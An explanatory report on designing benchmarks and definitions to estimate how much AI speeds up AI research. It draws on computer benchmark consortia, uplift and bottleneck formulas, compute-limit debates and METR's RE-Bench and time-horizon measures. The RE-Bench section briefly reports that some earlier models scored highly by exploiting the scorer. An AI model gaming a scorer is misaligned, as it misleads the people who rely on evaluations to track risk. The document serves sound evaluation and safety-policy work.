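# Designing trustworthy benchmarks for measuring how much AI accelerates AI research

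## Why safety policies need an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research

Companies that build advanced AI systems use them to help build the next ones. If the help is large enough, AI progress speeds up, and several developers' safety policies address that possibility. These policies commit a company to stronger safeguards, or to a new risk assessment, once its models reach a stated level, called a risk threshold. Many thresholds concern a model's abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Others depend on acceleration, which is the rate of AI progress divided by either an earlier rate or the rate without AI's help. To tell whether it has crossed an acceleration threshold, a company needs an acceleration estimate, meaning any figure that serves as evidence of acceleration.

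By simple counts, AI already does a large share of the work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Claude writes about 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By August, interactive AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with tools on an employee's behalf) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

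None of these figures is an acceleration estimate. An AI system can write nearly all of a company's code while the company progresses no faster than before, if writing code was never the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues did find that output per person rose as employees adopted the new tools. They also found that human attention had become a bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

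METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate acceleration itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the headline result was that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This compares the company's pace with its own past pace rather than with the pace it would have without AI.

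Whether a company has crossed a safety threshold can depend on an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it was close to its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and a week later it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data, so a lack of access doesn't obviously explain the doubt. On acceleration, METR writes that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's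 were very unsure how to combine it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to tie a company's duties to the speed of AI progress, rather than waiting to test each new model for dangerous abilities. Faster progress brings both AI's benefits and its destructive capabilities sooner, and defences may not keep up. Safety research could be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its success is harder to measure. Governments and other institutions take years to respond to a new technology, and AI does not obviously shorten that time. If the pace of progress doubles, a company that has allowed twelve months to prepare safeguards for the next level of capability has only six. The paper also lists factors that could limit the acceleration, above all shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work.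 Argument alone won't settle how large the acceleration is, so it needs to be measured.

### What AI research consists of

Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. Next they run the experiments, which can be as simple as starting a program or as hard as spreading a training run over many machines and stepping in when it begins to fail. Finally, they analyze the results and use the analysis to develop the next round of ideas.

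When Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026, AI had progressed unevenly across these stages. Coding agents had made large gains and were in wide use. In an early experiment on choosing ideas, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There was little data on whether AI helped monitor training runs. Most existing benchmarks tested software engineering, the part AI was already good at.

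This unevenness makes it risky to infer overall speed from any one stage. If a team spends two days writing an experiment and eight days waiting for it to run, an AI that writes perfect code instantly would save two of the ten days. The same AI might save a much larger share of the time for a team whose experiments finish in an hour. It might also save the first team more time by finding a faster experiment that answers the same question, but a test of coding speed would miss that gain because it comes from better experiment design.

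### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test that yields comparable scores. Most benchmarks of AI research work have four parts: a task, a scorer, a budget, and a baseline. For example, the task might be to speed up a script that trains an image classifier to 90% accuracy in 60 minutes on one chip, without losing accuracy. The scorer is a short program that runs the script the AI system submits, checks the accuracy on images the system could not access, and records the time. The budget is what the system may use on the attempt, such as eight hours and one chip. The baseline is what the result is compared with.

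Suppose the new script takes 20 minutes. It is three times as fast as the original, and one and a half times as fast as the 30-minute script that an experienced engineer produced in the same eight hours. Both figures are correct, and a company could publish either. The scorer and the time budget matter just as much. Without the accuracy check, the easiest way to get a high score is to stop training early. With a week instead of eight hours, both the system and the engineer might find more improvements, so the gap between them could grow or shrink.

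Even the best version of this test measures only one kind of work on one script. Concluding from it that "research at this company goes twice as fast" takes further steps, and each adds error. A more basic problem is that the score depends on choices the reader cannot see, which computer makers also ran into in the 1980s.

### SPEC and the TPC

Buyers comparing workstations in those years had to rely on figures such as MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* explains that some processor designs do more work per instruction than others, so a machine could execute more instructions per second and still finish the job later. Dhrystone and Whetstone, two popular test programs, were also flawed because they were small enough to fit in a processor's fast cache memory, they finished too quickly on newer machines to be timed accurately, and compiler writers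 could tune their products to them.

Irritation with all this led four computer makers (Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems and Sun Microsystems) and the trade newspaper *Electronic Engineering Times* to found the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, in the autumn of 1988. Co-founder John Mashey recalls in SPEC's account of its first thirty years that performance engineers were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks". SPEC is a benchmark consortium, a membership body that owns a benchmark, writes its rules and reviews the results published under its name. It had 22 vendors as members when Dixit wrote in the early 1990s, and now has more than 120 members, including universities and government agencies. Its tests cover processors, graphics, cloud services and the energy use of servers.

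SPEC's first suite, of October 1989, had the same parts as the invented example. The task was to run ten programs, among them a C compiler, a circuit simulator and a quantum chemistry application. The score was elapsed time, and the baseline was an older machine, the DEC VAX 780. For each program *i*, the ratio

r_i = (time on the VAX) / (time on the tested machine)

gives the speed relative to the VAX, so a machine that finishes in a tenth of the VAX's time gets a 10. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_10)^(1/10), which gives every program equal weight however long it runs. Dixit was uneasy about compressing a machine into one number, and SPEC urged vendors to publish all ten ratios. But buyers wanted a single number and SPEC supplied one.

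Database benchmarks had a similar history, with worse behaviour. From the mid-1980s vendors advertised results on TP1, a test from inside IBM that imitated cash-machine transactions. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes its two main flaws: it left out the network and the users, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised how vendors ran it. In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray and 24 collaborators published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required vendors to state the full cost of the system and to finish 95% of transactions in under a second. Gray also tied the size of the test database to the claimed speed, which stopped vendors from shrinking the database until it fitted in memory. A vendor claiming 100 transactions per second had to hold 10 million customer accounts, and one claiming 1,000 had to hold 100 million (DeWitt and Levine, *Not just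 correct, but correct and fast*).

The test was much better, but the situation got worse. Vendors dropped whichever requirements hurt their results and kept using the test's name. Customers could do little to check the results, because every major database vendor except IBM had put a clause in its licences that forbade benchmarking. This seems to be the most useful episode in the history for anyone designing a measure of AI acceleration, because a careful specification, written by experts and widely praised, did not change what vendors published until some body had authority over the results.

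That body was the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC. The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form it in August 1988, and by the 1990s it had 40 to 45 members, mostly hardware and software vendors. Its benchmarks measure how many transactions a system completes in a given time and what that performance costs. The first, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989. It adapted DebitCredit and required vendors to disclose their test data in full.

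TPC-A restored some order, but its scores still needed careful interpretation. The first published result, in 1990, was 33 transactions per second, and the highest ever was 3,692, or 111 times as many. Shanley, writing for the TPC itself, says that real database performance did not improve that much. Better hardware and software account for part of the rise. The first results were also poorly tuned, the test exposed faults that vendors then fixed, and vendors learned from one another how to run it well. Anyone who estimates the rate of AI progress from rising benchmark scores has to separate the same kinds of causes.

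### MLCommons

Machine learning ran into the measurement problem of the 1980s about thirty years later. Chip makers and cloud providers were competing to train neural networks faster, and the obvious measure, images processed per second, could mislead. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a standard image classifier. When the system processes about 4,000 images between updates, the model needs some 64 passes through the data to reach its target accuracy. At 16,000 images it can need more than 80, which is about 30% more computation. The larger setting makes it easier to spread the work over many chips, so images per second can greatly overstate how fast a system produces a finished model. Some other shortcuts speed up every step but leave the final model less accurate, which can't be seen until a full training run is over.

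An earlier competition, DAWNBench, dealt with this by timing the whole job. It ran from November 2017 to April 2018. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) says the main image task required entrants to train a model to 93% accuracy, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. Entrants could change almost anything, including the model. That freedom produced clever training methods, but made it hard to tell how much of a fast time was due to the chip and how much to the method.

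MLPerf, which researchers from industry and universities began planning in early 2018, kept DAWNBench's time-based measure and added a division with tighter rules, in which entrants train equivalent models. Mattson and colleagues name SPEC and the TPC as its inspiration. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) likens machine learning to computing in the 1980s, with its mix of real innovation and hype. In December 2020 the group became MLCommons, a consortium whose founding board included a Harvard professor and representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, according to Clarke's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf*. MLCommons now has more than 125 members and affiliates, ten benchmark suites and over 72,000 MLPerf results. It mostly measures how fast hardware and software do machine-learning work, though it has added measurements of AI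 risk and reliability.

Like the invented benchmark above, MLPerf's training test measures how long it takes to train a model to a target accuracy. But MLPerf scores the computer system on which engineers have made training faster, while a test of AI research ability scores an AI system that makes training faster itself.

### A different cost of error

An estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research that is too low can leave a company working without the safeguards that its own policy calls for. One that is too high can trigger costly measures before they are needed, and people may take the next warning less seriously. The harm from a misleading processor score is more limited, because the buyer overpays for a slow machine and will probably notice. What should the people who make acceleration estimates borrow from the organizations set up to prevent misleading processor scores?

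The two problems partly overlap, because regulators have already relied on consortium tests. SPEC developed a tool for rating the energy efficiency of servers, and in 2013 the US Environmental Protection Agency made testing with it mandatory for servers under its ENERGY STAR label. According to SPEC's timeline, the agency set efficiency thresholds based on the tool in 2018. An industry body's results can therefore have official consequences, at least when they measure something an engineer can meter directly, such as a server's power use.

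Acceleration is harder to assess because it is a property of a whole company at work and much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Rival companies would be among the best qualified to check the figure, but Anthropic wants to keep the evidence from them. SPEC and the TPC never faced this problem in the same form, because their members competed with products that were on sale.

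The incentives differ too. A computer vendor wants a high score, so its rivals know to look for errors that inflate it. An AI company may prefer a high figure when it talks to investors and a low one when it is close to a threshold. A test of AI research ability can also become outdated in months. By contrast, SPEC released a new processor suite in 2026, and ServeTheHome puts the average gap between versions over the past two decades at roughly ten years. Some of the consortia's practices, such as publishing the baseline and conditions with every score, still look easy to copy. Review by competitors, the practice the consortia have relied on most, looks much harder to copy.

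## What acceleration means as a quantity

Nobody can check an acceleration estimate without knowing which quantity it estimates. Four different ones go by names like "speed-up" or "productivity gain":

- how much faster someone finishes one particular task with AI than without it
- how much more a researcher gets done overall, which is the researcher's uplift
- how much faster a laboratory's research as a whole produces better ways of building AI
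- how much faster the laboratory's models improve

A large value of one quantity can go with a small value of the next. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives best guesses for most of the chain as of the start of April. By these guesses, AI cut the time people needed for many specific engineering and research tasks to between a third and a tenth of what it would have been. Yet engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were only about 1.6 times as productive as they would have been without AI, and AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The guesses are now old, but the reasons the speedup shrinks at each step still apply.

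### From one task to a whole week

Part of the gap comes from what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher has an AI build a web page for browsing old experiments, and the job takes one hour instead of the ten it would have taken by hand. The task went ten times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it. If the page is worth half an hour of ordinary work, the researcher lost half an hour by building it. People in the field call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". They are a reason to distrust answers to the question "how much longer would your current work take without AI?", because workers have already moved towards the tasks where AI helps most.

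The same problem affects estimates from records of work. In February, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings were roughly 1.5 to 13 times, but they cover only the tasks staff had chosen to do with the coding agent.

A better question is how much value AI provides. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers how much faster a company's employees would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to be equally happy without AI. This is serial uplift. Parallel uplift is how many times more employees, with the same mix of skills, the company would need to be equally happy without AI. Tenfold parallel uplift is worth much less than tenfold serial uplift because people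 can't do every part of a project at once. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) likewise asked about the speed of work and its value separately. When a survey asks only about "productivity", each respondent has to decide what the word means.

### The bottleneck formula

Even a researcher who never wastes an hour gains less overall than on the tasks where AI helps. Say that some body of work takes one unit of time without AI. A share *s* of that time goes on tasks that AI makes *k* times as fast, and the remaining 1 − *s* goes on tasks that AI doesn't affect. With AI, the faster part takes *s*/*k* and the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so the whole becomes

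1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625, and the whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would only raise that to 2, because the other half takes as long as ever. For the team in the earlier example, with two days of coding and eight of waiting, *s* is 0.2 and the ceiling is 1.25.

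The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. When coding becomes cheap, people may write more code for each idea, for example by testing ten variants of a method where they would once have thought hard and tested two. Economists describe how easily one kind of work can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the two kinds are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Higher values mean that more of one can make up for less of the other. If researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, their uplift *U* is

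U = [s·k^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives back the bottleneck formula, and as σ approaches 1 the expression becomes *k^s*. With *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 8, the uplift is 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.8 at σ = 1 and 4.5 at σ = 2. So even if we knew exactly how much faster coding has become, the uplift would still be very uncertain.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the amount of code is more informative than the speed of coding. He starts from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

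Anthropic's eight is the increase in the total amount of code, which depends on how many hours people spend coding as well as on *k*, the amount of code per hour of coding. Putting eight into the bottleneck formula as *k* therefore doesn't show that researchers are 1.8 times as productive. The formula also can't produce an eightfold rise in the total. If code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, sensible researchers will write more code only as fast as they get through everything else, so if coding was half the work, the total can at most double. Either code can partly stand in for other work, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

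Kwa explores the first possibility. He writes *M* for the growth in total code, which equals k^σ / U^(σ−1) under the same assumptions. He fixes *M* at 8 and *s* at 0.5, assumes that AI helps only with code, and works out what each value of σ would require. For comparison, the last column below uses the earlier formula with the hourly speed-up fixed at eight.

| σ | Hourly coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift | Uplift if hourly speed-up were 8 |
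|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.7 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding has become enormously faster and has freed many hours for other things. Researchers spend much more time coding if code is a good substitute, and a modest hourly speed-up can then produce the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because near σ = 1 the sensitivity of the uplift to σ is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4, close to the eightfold rise.

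Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Help with other work would increase the uplift. For example, if AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

The objections mostly concern whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. AI systems tend to write more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the real growth in code to 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful, and some people may write such code because working with AI is fun. Nate Rush,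 a colleague whose comment Kwa prints, supposes that AI is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code has very little value. That leaves about 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of only 1.6 in the simplest version of the model.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the rise, because code per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. That seems right, but the reply is weaker on barely useful code, which would probably have multiplied in those same months.

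The uplift also depends on *s*, the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. At σ = 1 the uplift is 8^s, which drops below 2 if *s* is less than a third. Anthropic's contributors also build products as well as doing research, so the average may not describe researchers. Kwa has shown that one unknown, σ, matters much less than it appeared to, but estimating uplift still requires data on how researchers spent their time and what the new code was worth.

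### Adding computing power

A laboratory's output depends on more than its researchers, because they need chips to run experiments. A simple way to include both is to make research output proportional to the square root of labour times compute:

R = √(L × C)

Here *L* is effective labour, the number of researchers multiplied by their uplift, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the output. With compute fixed, doubling the output takes four times the effective labour, and Kwa's 2.83 multiplies output by only 1.7.

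Redwood Research uses almost the same formula, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute to 0.45, so a fourfold serial uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research about 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, which faster research doesn't directly change. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If algorithmic progress becomes 2.15 times as fast and training runs keep growing at the same rate, total progress becomes (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the rate of total progress would take a serial uplift of about 5.3.

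Other conversions give very different answers. According to Redwood Research, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require an uplift of about 8. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so the required uplift would be about 40 if both figures refer to serial uplift. Redwood Research doubts that they do and suspects that the survey captured a general impression. Either way, a company and an outside reviewer could agree that uplift was fourfold and still disagree about whether progress had nearly doubled.

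Going faster is also different from continuing to speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. This matters because improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

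(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each factor measures how strongly one thing responds to another. The first is estimated at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For a runaway loop, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. A rough calculation from staff reports gives 9%, which is probably too high for the period it covers, although the response seems to be growing. A laboratory could therefore work much faster because of AI without having entered a runaway loop.

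### Does compute limit acceleration?

The square-root formula sets no upper limit on output. With compute fixed, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, and a million times the labour gives a thousand times the output. Whether research works like this is one of the main disputes about AI acceleration.

The case for a limit starts from the need to test ideas. AI workers could produce thousands of proposals a day, but someone has to run the experiments, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Josephson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, treats this as the central issue and argues that clever researchers can't get far without a lot of compute if the most important advances show their value only when tested with it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a point set by the compute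 available for training, and further improvements have no effect until the company buys more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. In its model, a slowdown in compute slows the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and software alone can't produce a runaway loop.

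However, researchers can replace some experiments with more thought by choosing more carefully what to test, designing smaller trials and getting more out of each result. Compute can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In this model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

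Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two inputs are substitutes. When compute was measured as raw computation, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies they are highly substitutable. But near-frontier experiments need more computation as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding labour without adding experiments produces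 no extra progress.

Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, which especially weakens the second estimate. The one-third ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

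Both sides can agree that compute is a bottleneck and still disagree about when it starts to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case of mild complementarity, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. With σ at 0.5 and equal weight on labour and compute, the same kind of formula gives a ceiling of 2. A ceiling of 30 would rule out an endless explosion but would still let a laboratory double its pace. Compute limits would therefore prevent a doubling only if labour and compute are strong complements, which the evidence doesn't establish.

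In a 2026 note for METR, two economists who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the debate needs experiments because its current data and assumptions are shaky. A laboratory could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

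### What a usable definition must fix

Any statement that progress is "twice as fast" needs a baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. A company could therefore find a large acceleration relative to 2023 that came mostly from a new training method, and none relative to 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) avoided this ambiguity by giving dates. It asked forecasters whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute counts an improvement in algorithms as the amount of extra computation that would have had the same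 effect. Anthropic's threshold, as paraphrased in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is instead relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, so applying it requires a judgment about when that period ended.

The kind of work matters as much. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's analysis concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed up progress on the narrow skills that improve algorithms while broader abilities lag behind. A definition of acceleration should say whether the narrow skills or the broader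 abilities have to speed up.

Quality also has to stay constant, or the comparison is between different products. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code written with AI is generally sloppier, and more often nobody understands it well. That may be acceptable for small experiments, but a fault in shared code can delay other teams by weeks. MLPerf can hold quality constant with its accuracy target. Research has no equivalent measure, so people need to judge the results, preferably without knowing which ones involved AI.

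Finally, a definition has to specify how to treat gains from money, staff and compute. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when one company's models suddenly improve faster, the cause could be an unusually large training run, or that a single data point may mean very little. Ordinary growth in these inputs can also be mistaken for AI's contribution. In Kwa's example, researchers reach an uplift of 3.5 while compute grows eightfold over two years. AI alone would double the pace of research, but the actual pace would be five times what it was.

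Cunningham and colleagues propose separating these effects by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. If staff account for 30% of a research budget and grow by 20% a year, while compute accounts for 70% and grows by 50%, research effort grows by about 41% a year even if AI makes no one more productive. An estimate of AI's effect should exclude that growth.

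AI workers run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A definition of acceleration that excludes every gain from compute would leave out much of the work those agents do, while one that includes every gain would count an ordinary purchase of chips as acceleration by AI. A measure of acceleration therefore has to separate the compute that runs AI workers from the compute that runs experiments and trains new models.

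## Tests in which AI systems do research tasks on their own

The easiest evidence to collect about acceleration is how well an AI system does a research task by itself. Outsiders can run such a test without access to a company's internal data and repeat it with each new model. But the test measures the system's ability, which only indirectly indicates how much faster a laboratory would work with it.

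*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has a design typical of tests that a program can score. Each of its 18 tasks starts from a published machine-learning method with working code. The agent receives a description of the problem, the method's current results and a list of the files it may edit. It proposes a change, the test's software makes the edit and runs the experiment, and the agent receives a score on a validation set, which is data reserved for checking progress. After 100 rounds, the software takes the version with the best validation score and runs it once on a separate test set that the agent never had access to. The separate test set matters because choosing the best of 100 validation scores partly selects for luck.

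All six agents in the study used the same model, GPT-5.4, and differed in their scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The most elaborate scaffold averaged 0.193 on the study's scale. The simplest, which kept a change only if it improved the score, averaged 0.192, and the other four did much worse. So a score measures a model together with its scaffold, and a low one may only mean that the testers chose a poor scaffold.

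### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, became the template for comparing AI agents with human experts at research engineering. One of its seven tasks is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what the script does. Others involve writing a fast program for a graphics chip, repairing a damaged model, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, who worked under the same conditions as the agents.

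The tasks have different units, such as seconds and error rates, so METR put them on a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting result comes from the working but mediocre solution that everyone receives, and the reference result comes from a strong solution that the task's designers wrote. An attempt scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting result, 1 if it equals the reference result, and more than 1 if it beats the reference. When the result is a running time, METR used its logarithm so that each halving of the time counts equally. Of the human attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% scored 1 or more.

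The choice of scale affects how impressive a result looks. Suppose an agent raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 83%, and the reference solution gets 84%. RE-Bench divides the agent's improvement by the reference solution's, which gives a score of 0.75. Zou and colleagues divide by the range from the worst possible result to the best, so the same improvement would score 0.03. RE-Bench's scores are easier to interpret, but they depend on how hard the designers worked on the reference solution.

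Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they found the easy improvements almost at once, but they gained little from further time. The experts spent much of the first two hours learning the problem and then kept improving. METR also let both sides split their time into several attempts and keep the best result, which suited agents that worked fast and erratically.

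Those results are now outdated. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on RE-Bench that leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15% of its collection, cut the model's overall result by 40% (METR, 2026). METR judged the high scores legitimate, though some earlier models had scored highly on RE-Bench by exploiting the scorer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. RE-Bench's comparison of humans and AI depended on the time allowed, which is still a good reason to distrust any human-AI ratio given without a time budget.

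### From success rates to a time horizon

Once models beat most people on a set of tasks, their scores on it are little use for measuring further progress. METR's time horizon is meant to place all models, weak and strong, on one scale that has meaning outside the test. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. Then it runs each AI agent on the same tasks and records its successes and failures. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each agent, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write the curve is

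p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the agent's chance of success and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. *H* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. With *H* at 8 hours and *b* at 1, the agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails on half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, so the horizon doesn't mean it can be trusted with a day's work. The agent itself may finish such a task in minutes. People who want more reliability often quote the 80% horizon, which is two hours in this example. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% and 20% points aren't independent of the 50% point. METR (2026) pointed out that an agent that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the better results flatten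 the curve.

The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which all have checkable answers.

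This was faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra thought a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was bold. By March, she thought it was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### How firm the horizons are

Estimates of the doubling time have been more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in late November. METR had averaged the times of the successful human attempts at each task and treated that average as exact. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks no human completed, whose lengths METR had to estimate another way. Each variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

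Horizon estimates depend heavily on how human completion times are handled. People differ widely in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that spread would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because when half the experts fail a task, the other half's times understate its difficulty. In its own March note, METR estimates that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible.

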